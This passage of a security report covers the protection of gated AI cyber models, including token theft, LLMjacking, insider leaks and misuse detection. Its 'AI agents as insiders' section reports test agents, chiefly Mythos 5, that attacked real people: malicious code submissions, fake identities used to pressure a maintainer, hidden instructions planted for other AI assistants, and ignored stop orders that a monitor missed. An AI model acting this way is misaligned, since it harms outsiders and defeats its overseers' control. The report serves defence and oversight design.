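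Forrester also notes that only one of the two passkeys has to be a hardware key. If the other is a synced passkey, a thief will target that one. OpenAI could close this gap by unlocking the restricted models only in sessions started with the hardware key.

### What an employer's attestation proves

OpenAI's strictest rules apply to individuals, but only organisations can get Daybreak Red. Advanced Account Security isn't available for enterprise-managed accounts. Under the rules announced in April, an organisation can instead attest that its single sign-on (one company login for many services) includes phishing-resistant authentication. Protection for the most dangerous models may therefore depend on what a customer says about its own security.

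Such a statement shows only that somebody signed it, but it has some value because a customer that signs falsely risks losing its access. A company could truthfully say that its single sign-on uses passkeys while still letting an employee who left hers at home log in with a password and a code. The callers in TechRadar's article would look for that employee. The statement also doesn't require hardware keys, and it may stop being true a month later if an administrator makes an exception for a contractor.

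The developer could require the customer's sign-on system to report which method the person used for each login, and refuse any session that began with something weaker than a passkey. An intruder who controlled the sign-on system could forge that report, but the check would still catch forgotten exceptions, which are probably far more common than such forgery. Someone judging the programme could ask what share of last month's logins used a hardware key and which accounts are exempt. They could also have a tester ring the help desk, claim to have lost a key and see how staff respond.

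### Why a passkey doesn't protect the session

The site checks the passkey only at login, then issues a session token and checks only the token afterwards. If an infostealer copies the token, a thief can load it into his own browser and the site will treat him as the engineer. He never has to log in, so a hardware key protects her no better against this theft than a weak password.

Thieves can use "anti-detect" browsers to imitate the victim's device and send traffic through a proxy near her home, so that the login seems to come from her area. In 2024 Google began encrypting sensitive data in its Chrome browser to stop infostealers, but their makers soon found workarounds.

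The best public measurement comes from *Signing in without actually signing in*, by Okta, which sells login systems. Okta's researchers searched a 7 GB collection of stolen data for the patterns of known tokens and counted those whose expiry date had not passed. The collection covered 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries, and criminals had released it free on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026.

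The researchers found 561 Anthropic tokens on 404 machines, about 7% of the total, and 164 of the tokens had not expired. They also found 2,937 encrypted tokens, most of them issued by OpenAI. A thief can't read an encrypted token but may still be able to replay it. Counting both the encrypted tokens and a related type, 1,843 had not expired. The researchers also found 24 working API keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI and two other services.

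An unexpired token may no longer work, because the service can cancel it early or reject it when it comes from an unfamiliar network address. The 9,213 unexpired Google tokens cover every Google service, so they are weak evidence about AI accounts. Criminals release free samples to attract subscribers, and they may have sold the most valuable accounts elsewhere. Okta sells a product that detects replayed tokens, which gives it a reason to stress the problem. Still, finding 164 unexpired Anthropic tokens in one small free sample suggests that this kind of theft is routine.

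### The market for stolen access

Security researchers call the use of someone else's AI account LLMjacking. Sysdig, a cloud security company, dates the first documented attacks to mid-2024. In November 2026, Google and its incident-response firm Mandiant described the trade in *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), drawing on break-ins that Mandiant had investigated. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the thieves used API keys, cloud credentials and active session tokens. Some thieves specialise in breaking into accounts, while others run gateways called "LLM Mixers", which pool stolen accounts and resell access to them.

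*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) shows how large these thefts can be. In one case, thieves made more than 500,000 calls to a model in under eight hours, or over 17 a second. In another, a reseller offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month while the victim was billed almost $1 million. One intruder created and deleted short-lived accounts to evade controls, and watched the victim's billing page to track the charges. These cases come from companies that called in Mandiant, so they may be worse than average.

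People also buy cheap AI access that doesn't come from stolen accounts. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, found sellers offering discounts of 70% to 90%. One of them, Poison Claude, had nearly 900 active users and ran on hoarded free cloud credits rather than hijacked logins.

Saving money is only one reason attackers use other people's AI access. Symantec, another security firm, set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and logged more than 127,000 requests, many of them scans or attempts to use stolen API keys. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports the researchers' explanation that this access also hides attackers and protects them from bans. A verified defender's account would also have looser safeguards, so it should sell for more.

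All these cases concern ordinary accounts, and there seems to be no public case of a thief using a stolen token or password to enter a verified defender's account. This is only weak reassurance, because the programmes are young and neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to publicise a theft.

*Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) describes the nearest public case. Researchers at the security company Hacktron, who meant no harm, broke into the server that hosts OpenAI's user forum. A flaw in OpenAI's single sign-on then let them into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in to the forum. Through an OpenAI employee's account, they reached an internal software repository. OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the report. Members of Trusted Access for Cyber had used the forum to complain about failed checks, so some of the exposed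 accounts probably belonged to verified defenders. Passkeys would probably not have protected them, because the flaw let the researchers skip the login.

### Making a stolen token useless

Shortening sessions is the easiest remedy. A token stolen at a random moment has an average of 15 days left in a 30-day session, but only four hours in an eight-hour session. Shorter sessions would therefore make much of the old stolen data on sale useless. They help less against a thief who acts immediately, since four hours is enough for about 250,000 calls at the rate of Mandiant's busiest case.

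Tying the token to a device goes further. The device creates a private key, as with a passkey, but uses it throughout the session instead of only at login. Three standards do this in different places:

- **DPoP** (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) makes a program sign a short statement with each request, naming the address it is calling and the time. A stolen token without the matching signature fails.
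- **Mutual TLS** makes the program prove its identity with a certificate when it opens the encrypted connection. The server accepts the token only over a connection that used the right certificate.
- **Device-bound session credentials** do a similar job for browsers. The site issues a token that lasts only minutes, and the browser must sign a new challenge to renew it. A copied token soon expires, and the thief can't renew it.

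The private key should be stored in the device's security chip, because malware could copy it from an ordinary file along with the token. Chrome now supports device-bound sessions (The Hacker News, *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA*, 2026), but each site also has to add support, and Okta says adoption is at an early stage.

API keys need separate treatment. As Forrester points out, nobody could automate anything if every call from a program required someone to touch a security key, but without that step the program must store something worth stealing. Okta recommends replacing permanent keys with tokens that expire quickly. Anthropic turns API keys off in its two upper tiers, so there are no keys to steal. Where keys remain, the owner can limit each one to certain models and a daily volume.

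| Measure | What it stops | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sessions | Use of tokens bought days or weeks after the theft | A thief who acts at once, or malware that waits for the next login | More frequent logins |
| Device-bound tokens | Replay on another machine | Malware that sends requests from the victim's own machine | New software at both ends |
| Address allowlist | Requests from outside an approved network | An intruder already inside the network | Awkward for travel, home working and cloud jobs whose addresses change |
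| Limits on models and volume | Bulk resale, and use of a restricted model with an ordinary key | A few well-chosen requests | Large legitimate scans hit the limit |
| Managed workstation | Most infostealers, because the machine runs only approved programs | A flaw in an approved program | A second machine per person, and staff to maintain it |

For an organisation with a fixed network, an allowlist like the one for GPT-6 Cyber is probably the best first step, because it blocks most replay now and doesn't depend on changes to browsers and sites. It won't stop an attacker who works from inside the network. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours. Volume limits mainly prevent large bills. They would have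 cut short the 500,000 calls, but a criminal who wants one exploit may stay well below any limit high enough for an engineer's normal work.

An evaluator can easily test these controls by copying a live token from an approved machine to an outside laptop and trying to use it. If the model responds, the token isn't bound to the approved machine, even if it's documented as bound.

### One theft with and without these controls

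Suppose the engineer at the hospital software firm uses the same laptop for work and games. On Friday morning she logs in with her hardware key and starts a session that lasts 30 days. At six that evening she installs a pirated game that contains an infostealer. (Okta's collection included a machine infected through a doctored copy of the game Hearts of Iron IV, and the stolen data included OpenAI session data.) The malware copies her session token and uploads it. By nine a buyer has loaded the token into an anti-detect browser, behind a proxy in her city. He sends a request every minute until she starts work at eight on Monday morning, for a total of 3,540 requests over 59 hours. Even then she has no particular reason to notice, and the token remains valid for almost four more weeks.

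If the firm had given her a managed workstation for this work, the game would not have installed, and that would usually have stopped the attack. But the malware could still have got in through a flaw in an approved program, again at six. When the buyer tried the token at nine, it would have failed because his machine couldn't produce the signature, his address wasn't on the list, and her eight-hour session, started at eleven in the morning, had ended at seven.

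The thief gets nothing unless he controls her workstation and sends his requests through it while the session is live. On Friday that gives him one hour, or 60 requests at the same pace. If nobody finds the malware over the weekend, he can start again on Monday, up to the daily limit.

Sixty requests may still be enough for one good exploit. They would come from the account holder's machine, on her network, in a session she opened with her own key, so the login controls could not detect the attacker. Detection would have to rely on the requests.

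## Preventing leaks by insiders and contractors

An employee or contractor with a working login does not need to steal one. The best-known failure of a gated cyber programme so far involved such a person and began the day the programme opened.

### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since Anthropic announced it on 7 April. Bloomberg relied on documents and one person, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reported that the group used a private Discord channel to gather information about unreleased AI models.

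One member of the group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says this gave the group part of what it needed. The group also had to guess the model's address, using details of Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says the group used the contractor's credentials, while The Next Web says only that the contractor seems to have helped. Most likely, the group used a valid login to enter a supplier's systems and the guessed address to request the right model.

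The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story two weeks later. Members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that the access was real. Only the source's word supports the claim that they avoided cyberattacks and used the model for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, and had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond them. *Unauthorized Users Accessed Claude Mythos, New Reports Suggest* (Alger, 2026) describes such suppliers as companies that help Anthropic develop its models. Anthropic did not confirm the guessed address, the start date or the contractor's role. It doesn't seem to have published the outcome of its investigation, so nobody outside the company can say how many people used the model, what they asked it or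 whether anyone else got in the same way.

The table sets each reported step beside a control that would probably have stopped it or exposed it sooner.

| Step | Who vouches for it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers learn how Anthropic names its models | Bloomberg's reporting | Assume that outsiders know every model's name |
| A contractor's login opens a supplier's systems | Anthropic was investigating the supplier route; the contractor's part comes from Bloomberg | Limit the login to the contractor's current task |
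| The group guesses an address and the model answers | Bloomberg's reporting | Check on every request that this account may use this model |
| Other members use the model | Bloomberg's reporting | Tie each login to one person's device |
| Use continues for two weeks | Bloomberg's reporting, with a live demonstration | Alert staff when an unapproved account reaches a restricted model |
| Someone tells a journalist | Bloomberg | Plant a decoy address that raises an alarm |

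Checking every request against a list of approved accounts matters most, because it works even if the contractor is dishonest and the model's address is public. The group had to guess the address, which suggests that nobody had approved the contractor to use the model. If so, a server that checked the list would have refused the request.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen." About 40 companies had the model, and Lindner thought thousands of their staff probably had access. A leak is likely when that many people have access, but this one seems to have come through a supplier rather than any of those companies. A developer that counts only approved users will underestimate its exposure, because the risk depends on how many people could reach the model if they tried. Lindner also concluded that China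 must already have broken in, but his only argument was that a random group had done so.

Tech Brew (2026) pointed out in its headline that the "random Discord group" had Mythos before CISA, the US government agency that helps defend American infrastructure.

### Institutions that lost dangerous material

Anthropic's supplier may have vetted its contractor lightly. In three older cases, institutions vetted their people far more thoroughly and still lost dangerous material.

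In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in the United States. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI closed the case in 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. The FBI traced the spores to a flask in his care, although more than 100 other people could have obtained material from it. A National Academies committee reviewed the laboratory work in 2011 and found the genetic evidence consistent with the flask as the source, but said the science alone could not establish where the spores came from.

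If the FBI was right, Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on US defenses against anthrax, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later found that he would have lost his security clearance if the people vetting him had followed up on his psychiatric history. Door records showed him alone in the containment laboratory late at night in the weeks before the letters, but investigators realized only years later that these records mattered. The laboratory allowed scientists to work there alone, so nobody was present to see what he did.

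In March 2017 WikiLeaks began to publish Vault 7, a collection of documents about the CIA's hacking tools. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the leak. Schulte had passed the agency's vetting, but he later fell out with a colleague, and with managers over how they handled the quarrel. Managers withdrew his administrator rights in April 2016. According to prosecutors, he could still get into the system and used that access to restore it to a point before the change, copy a backup and delete the logs.

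A CIA task force found that users of this system shared administrator passwords, that there were no effective controls on removable drives, and that users could access old data indefinitely. The system also did not monitor what each user did. The CIA learned of the theft when WikiLeaks published the material more than ten months later. The task force warned that if a foreign state had taken the data and not published it, the agency might still not know.

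The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, had a similar loss with worse consequences. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools in August 2016. Nobody has publicly established how it got them. Courts convicted a contractor, Harold Martin, and an employee, Nghia Pho, of taking NSA material home, but neither was charged with supplying the group. The NSA had tightened its controls after Edward Snowden, another contractor, leaked documents in 2013, but in 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had not effectively cut the number of users with privileged access or extended its stronger login checks to all of the riskiest users.

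One of the published tools was EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows. Former officials told *The Washington Post* that the NSA had warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. On 12 May, 59 days after the patch was released, the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted around a third of National Health Service trusts in England. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for the attack.

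Background checks did not prevent the losses at Fort Detrick or the CIA, partly because people change after a check and partly because one trusted person could do too much alone. The CIA and the NSA also lost files, and a copied file can't be revoked like a login.

### Controls on people with access

The simplest control is to give access to as few people as possible. If the hospital software firm has 40 engineers and four of them test login pages, only those four need the model. Their access should also end when the task does. If each member of a full 75-person Red Team Access group needs the model one week in four, and access expires after each job, about 19 accounts are active in a typical week. The other 56 are useless to anyone who bribes their owners. Expiry also removes access from people who change teams or leave, which administrators often forget to do.

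Requiring managers to renew access fails when approval becomes automatic. A manager who gets 30 renewal requests every Monday will soon approve them all without reading them. An evaluator can check for this by asking how many requests managers turned down last quarter, and by picking ten active accounts and asking each owner what job the access is for.

Shared accounts undermine the other controls because the log shows which team made a request but not which person. Each person therefore needs their own login, and each log entry should record the person's name, the task and the system under test. The logs must also go to a machine that the user can't alter. Schulte could delete records of his activity because an administrator of the system also controlled its logs. An evaluator could test the logs by choosing an exploit from last month and asking who requested it, why, and who approved the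 job. If the firm needs a week of interviews to answer, its logs are not good enough.

Suppliers need the same rules as the developer and its customers. The supplier should give the developer a list of named people who can reach each restricted model, and the developer should refuse everyone else at its own server so that it doesn't have to trust the supplier's settings. After a misconfigured test environment that one partner had built led to four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems, Anthropic announced requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Those requirements cover testing partners, so a contractor doing other work could still be the weak point.

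Employers need to keep checking people after they are admitted, mostly through ordinary management. Someone has to notice when an employee changes role, faces discipline or gives notice, and remove their access the same day. A second administrator should then try the old login, because managers at the CIA removed Schulte's rights without making sure the removal had worked. Staff also need a private way to report a debt, a stranger's unusual offer or a threat against them before it leads to a leak. Repeating criminal-record checks helps somewhat, but they only identify people already known to the police.

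Decoys can expose an insider whom all other checks have missed. A developer could invent a model name that follows its usual pattern but leads to no real model, and set an alarm for any request to it. No honest user would have a reason to call that name, so even one request would justify a phone call. The Discord group, which guessed addresses, might well have tried a decoy as well as the real one. A firm can also plant a fake flaw report in its files, containing a login that raises an alarm when someone tries it. Decoys don't catch insiders who open only the files for their own job, or who helped set up the decoys.

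### What these controls cost

Most people whom an insider-detection system flags will be innocent. Suppose that five of 5,000 users leak something in a year, and that the system flags 90% of leakers and 1% of everyone else. It will flag four or five leakers and about 50 honest people, so around 11 in 12 of those flagged will be innocent. If the firm treats each alert as an accusation, good engineers will leave, and some of those who stay will resent it. The Vault 7 case suggests that such resentment is also a security risk, since Schulte's grievance with his managers came before the theft. After a first alert, someone who knows the work should therefore ask the user about it before the firm considers a suspension.

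Detailed logs also intrude on privacy. They record what an employee did every minute, and may contain clients' secrets and details of unpatched flaws, which makes them worth stealing. The firm should limit who can read the logs and delete them on a fixed schedule. In some countries it also has to negotiate monitoring with staff representatives. A German employer, for example, generally needs the agreement of its elected works council before it introduces technology that can monitor staff.

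The third drawback is delay, the one that most tempts people to break the rules. If an attack starts at two in the morning and the only person who can renew access is asleep, an engineer will borrow a colleague's login. Hospitals solve a similar problem with "break-glass" access to patient records, which is immediate but alerts a supervisor and requires an explanation afterwards. A gated programme can offer similar emergency access for ordinary defensive work, but it should be more reluctant to offer it for exploit development, which is rarely as urgent.

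### Leaked findings and exploits

An insider can also steal what the model has already produced. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Until the patches reached users, a list of those vulnerabilities would have been worth more to many attackers than an account with access to the model, because they would not have had to search for the vulnerabilities themselves.

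The size of such a loss depends on how many unpatched flaws a firm has on file. On average,

$$\text{unpatched flaws on file} = \text{flaws found per week} \times \text{weeks to patch each one}$$

A firm that finds ten flaws a week and takes eight weeks to patch each one has about 80 unpatched flaws on file at any time. If it patches each one in two weeks, it has about 20, so a thief gets a quarter as many. Faster patching therefore reduces what a leak can expose. The firm could instead slow its search to match its repairs, but this would leave undiscovered flaws for attackers to find.

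The firm can also divide access to the remaining material. An engineer repairing a flaw usually needs to know where it is and how to trigger it, but doesn't need a finished exploit that takes over the machine. The firm can keep exploits in a separate store, open each one only to the people working on that flaw, and delete it once they have tested the patch. The CIA, by contrast, left old data open to users indefinitely. Someone could still photograph a screen under these restrictions, but each person would have access to less material.

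Flaw reports also pass from one organization to another. For example, a tester might send one to a client, who forwards it to a supplier, who pastes it into a repair ticket that 200 people can read. Security firms that scan code for many customers hold the largest collections of these reports. An evaluator could plant a harmless fake report at the start of this chain and count how many people can open it a month later.

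If a report does leak, the firm should tell the software's maker immediately, even if doing so is embarrassing. The NSA's warning gave Microsoft time to release a patch before EternalBlue became public, but WannaCry still hit users who hadn't installed it. Users now have less time to install patches. Fortune (2026) argued after the Discord leak that AI finds and exploits flaws so quickly that defenders may be left exposed.

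### AI agents as insiders

Verified defenders increasingly hand their work to AI agents, models that take many steps on their own using tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent acts with its user's permissions and can misuse them without any person deciding to. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that insider risk, as US agencies define it, requires authorised access and harmful acts but not intent to harm. An agent can therefore be an insider, but most existing insider-risk programmes cover only "a person" or "personnel".

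The clearest example comes from AISI, which tests models for the British government. As a trusted testing partner, it could turn off developers' cyber filters, a privilege much like the one verified defenders get. In July 2026 AISI had seven models try to break into simulated networks, in 122 runs. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions outside the task, some of them targeting real people, in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs.

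In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It created several fake identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, and edited its earlier posts to look harmless when someone challenged it. It also planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent left notes on the code-sharing site GitHub about accounts it had created, which later agents found and used. Cutting off AISI's access to Mythos 5 would have stopped the agents but left those accounts in place.

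The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it three days later, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. Nobody had been watching the agents live. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no permitted solution. But Mythos 5 also broke the limits in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

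A clear instruction not to attack might not have stopped the agent. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the agent from just before the malicious submission. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test to the summary the agent was using as its memory. They let it continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated tools to prevent real harm. After about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that an attack was out of scope and would harm someone. With all 16, it still attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

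The agent might give such limits less weight in its memory than in a user's instructions, where they normally appear. It may also have guessed correctly that it was in a simulation. Still, a 12% failure rate would be unacceptable for a human tester who had a written order to stop. Five of the six other models in the comparison also often attacked after acknowledging, when asked, that doing so would hurt real people. One of the five was Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic now offers to verified defenders. The exception was Opus 5.5, but the researchers think it may have behaved better partly because it suspected a test. OpenAI's models are not clearly improving either. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

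In one of Anthropic's own four incidents, Mythos 5 got into a security company's database. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the partner's set-up left the connection open. The model published a malicious package in the public library from which most Python programs get their components, and 15 systems installed it. One of those systems leaked a login, which the model used to enter the database. Anthropic later found that the standard cyber filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely. Verified defenders get looser versions of those filters, so their access needs other safeguards.

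Reading an agent's stated reasons is not a reliable way to monitor it. Anthropic tried a monitor that reviewed agents' written reasoning afterwards, and it missed the Mythos 5 case because the agent's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Monitors that watched live and could block an action caught the behaviour reliably.

Network limits should come before any monitor. When the engineer at the hospital software firm sets an agent to test a login page, the agent should run on a machine that can reach only the test copy. It should have its own identity in the logs and its own login, which expires when the job ends. If it needs to create an account, publish code or write to someone outside the firm, a person should approve it first. Approvals will slow the work, though a test on a private copy should seldom need one. In Gekker et al., experts ranked permission rules for AI agents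 third among all their priorities for AI security.

The firm can test these limits by giving the agent a task with no permitted solution and placing a decoy system just outside the boundary. Anthropic has added a similar impossible task to its pre-release tests to see whether a model will misbehave. The firm should assume the agent will misbehave, and check that the network blocks its attempt to reach the decoy and that someone gets an alert within minutes.

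## Detecting misuse of a verified account and cutting it off

The engineer at the hospital software firm may have malware on her workstation that sends requests through her session, or she may be paid to send them herself. Either way, her account passes every admission and login check, so its activity is the only evidence of misuse.

### Signals of misuse

The simplest signs of misuse are changes in where a session comes from. If a defender's browser sends a request from Leeds at 9:00 and the same session turns up in Singapore at 9:40, somebody has probably copied the session token. Kirk recommends watching for such changes throughout a session. This catches careless thieves, but it misses a thief who uses a nearby proxy and an anti-detect browser, or who works through malware on the defender's own machine.

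High volume is a good sign of resale, because resellers make far more requests than one engineer does. Victims often notice the cost first. Kirk describes a software architect who opened his bill in April and found $25,000 of use he had not authorised. Anyone who relies on a monthly bill may not notice a theft for several weeks. Odd hours are weaker evidence than they used to be, since defenders now leave AI agents running overnight. Comparing an account with its own history makes more sense. If an account scans the same code at two every night, another scan is normal, but a first request about another company's network at that hour is worth checking.

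Comparing requests with the account's approved scope, meaning the systems it may test, often gives better evidence. If the firm has registered its login page, a test server and three code repositories, a request to attack a bank's website is suspicious wherever it comes from, and whether a thief or a bribed user sent it. This check fails when the attacker wants something within the scope. A criminal who plans to attack hospitals would ask for exploits against hospital software, which the engineer is approved to test.

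Developers can also check what a user asks the model to do. In May 2026 OpenAI said its safeguards still blocked verified users from deploying malware, hiding from monitoring, keeping access to a hacked machine, stealing credentials or exploiting third parties' systems. Testers have bypassed AI safeguards, so a developer should also treat a blocked request as a sign of possible misuse, especially if the user keeps rewording it.

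### Why a penetration tester looks like an attacker

A penetration tester's job is to imitate a criminal. She scans the client's network, steals a password, moves from machine to machine and tries to avoid the security staff, because the client wants to know whether they would notice an attack.

One of OpenAI's own examples shows how little a request reveals about whether an account is being misused. In August, OpenAI published a prompt that GPT-5.6-Cyber answered under Daybreak Red and OpenAI's other models refused. The prompt was a request for a tool that gets past a Mac's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's cookies. An infostealer does much the same thing, since those cookies can include session tokens. A tester might use the tool to show a client what a thief could take. Whether this counts as credential theft depends on whose cookies they are, which the prompt didn't specify. An alarm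 triggered by every such request would be useless in a Red account.

Unlike an attacker, a genuine tester has the target's permission, in a contract that names the systems, the dates and someone at the client who can confirm the job. A programme could collect these details before each test, in a form that software can compare with the account's requests. If the target isn't on the list or the dates have passed, the system would pause the work and a reviewer would phone the client. The reviewer should find the phone number independently, since a front company would supply an accomplice's number.

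OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* leaves most of the work of detecting and stopping misuse to customers. It tells them to compare each sensitive action an agent proposes with the approved scope before the action runs, hold doubtful actions for a person to review, and stop everything if the reviewing system is down. This should prevent many accidents, but an intruder who controls the customer's systems can turn the check off. The intruder couldn't do that if the developer ran the check against its own copy of the approved target list.

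### Most alarms are false

Suppose a programme has 10,000 accounts and five of them are compromised. A detector flags 90% of the compromised accounts and 1% of the others. It will flag 4.5 compromised accounts on average and about 100 honest ones, or 104 in all. The chance that a flagged account is really compromised is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 5}{0.9 \times 5 + 0.01 \times 9{,}995} \approx 4.3\%$$

As with insider alerts, most of the alarms are false (about 96%). The effect of adding a second signal with the same error rates depends on how the developer combines the two.

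| Rule for raising an alarm | Compromised accounts flagged, of 5 | Honest accounts flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| Either of two independent signals | 4.95 | 199 | 2% |
| Both of two independent signals | 4.05 | 1 | 80% |
| Both, when half the honest accounts that trip one also trip the other | 4.05 | 50 | 7% |

Requiring both signals removes nearly all the false alarms, but misses about one compromised account in five instead of one in ten. Most of the reduction in false alarms is lost if the signals are related. A new country and a new device are related, because an engineer who takes a borrowed laptop to a conference abroad triggers both. A new country and an unapproved target are much closer to independent, because travelling doesn't change what she is supposed to test.

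The number of human reviewers needed depends on how often the detector produces those 104 flags. At two hours per case, 104 cases a month take 208 hours, which is more than one full-time reviewer can handle. If the detector flags 1% of honest accounts every day, those 208 hours of work recur daily and require about 25 reviewers. Reviewers have to be skilled enough to judge an exploit, and they will read about many companies' unpatched flaws, so each of them is another potential source of insider leaks.

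Starting with an automated check saves reviewers' time. The system can ask the user to touch her hardware key before it continues. This takes an honest user ten seconds and stops a thief who has only a copied token. Malware might trick her into touching the key, and a bribed engineer would pass the check, so a reviewer should ask about the job if the requests still look wrong. The system can also limit the account while someone investigates. In early 2026, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company sent suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the weaker GPT-5.2. It also told users when this happened, which was fair to honest users but would have alerted a thief.

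OpenAI's current rules for its cyber models are stricter. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may suspend access, normally for up to seven days unless the customer appeals. If the customer attaches an identifier for each user to its requests, OpenAI may suspend just one person, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation, which gives customers a strong reason to supply them. But the customer's own software writes the identifier, so a thief with the API key could make one up. And if OpenAI sends a warning to a mailbox the thief controls, he learns that he has been noticed and the owner may never see it.

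### Keeping records of secret work

Some misuse is visible only across many requests, so someone has to keep those requests to detect it. One request might ask how a login page handles errors, another how a certain server stores passwords, and a third how to move data out of a network undetected. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports OpenAI's argument that such requests can look like ordinary research separately but like an attempted attack together.

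Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that since 9 June 2026 the company has itself kept prompts and answers for 30 days for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of that class. Staff can't read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged material, and each time they do, it is recorded in a log they can't alter. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements, under which a developer deletes a customer's data after answering, and that customers couldn't opt out.

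Defenders have good reason to object to the developer keeping 30 days of records. Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. At that rate, 30 days of records would describe about 5,000 flaws, many still unpatched, and a thief who broke into the store would get every partner's work at once. Yet 30 days is short for an investigation. If an intruder goes unnoticed for 60 days, the developer will have deleted the records of his first 30 days of requests, unless an alarm caused it to keep them.

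Both companies have since looked for a compromise. OpenAI announced its version, Private Safety Processing, in August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's with encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across requests. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity. In its setup instructions for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI tells customers with zero retention to make sure this system is in place.

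Anthropic followed in September with *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud account, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials, and send what they find to the customer's staff. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the change to pushback from businesses.

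| Who holds the content | Who can investigate an alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, for 30 days | The developer's reviewers | One store holds many customers' secrets |
| The customer; the developer sees the type and severity of each alert | The customer, who may share evidence | The developer can't easily tell a false alarm from a real one |
| The customer; alerts go to the customer's staff | The customer | A dishonest or compromised customer may ignore the alert |
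| Nobody | Nobody, once the answer is finished | Slow attacks spread over many requests |

Customer-held records work well when a thief has stolen one employee's login, because the firm wants to catch the thief and knows what its engineer should be doing. They work badly when the customer is a front company, or when an intruder controls the firm's cloud account and can delete the evidence. A developer that sees only an alert's category also has little information for telling real alerts from false ones, and 96% of alarms may be false.

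Until its new system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the Fable models with no data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that real-time filters and enforcement still apply. But Anthropic argues that checking each interaction and then discarding it is not enough, so by its reasoning these customers have weaker protection for now. The published exception doesn't mention the Mythos models.

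For gated models, a better compromise would be to keep prompts and answers separate from usage records. The developer could keep times, devices, network addresses and request counts for a year, since these rarely reveal a flaw but are often enough to expose a stolen session. The customer would hold the prompts and answers, with a copy that its own administrators can't delete, and both sides would receive each alert. If the developer needed to read the content, it could ask for the requests behind one alert, and suspend the account if the customer refused. The target list needs more protection than the other usage records, because it shows which companies are having their defences tested and when.

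### Revoking access

Once the evidence is strong enough, the developer has to do several things in the right order.

1. **Suspend the account.** The developer blocks new requests and preserves the records before they expire. If the intruder may have controlled an administrator's account, it suspends the whole organisation, because he could have added users of his own.
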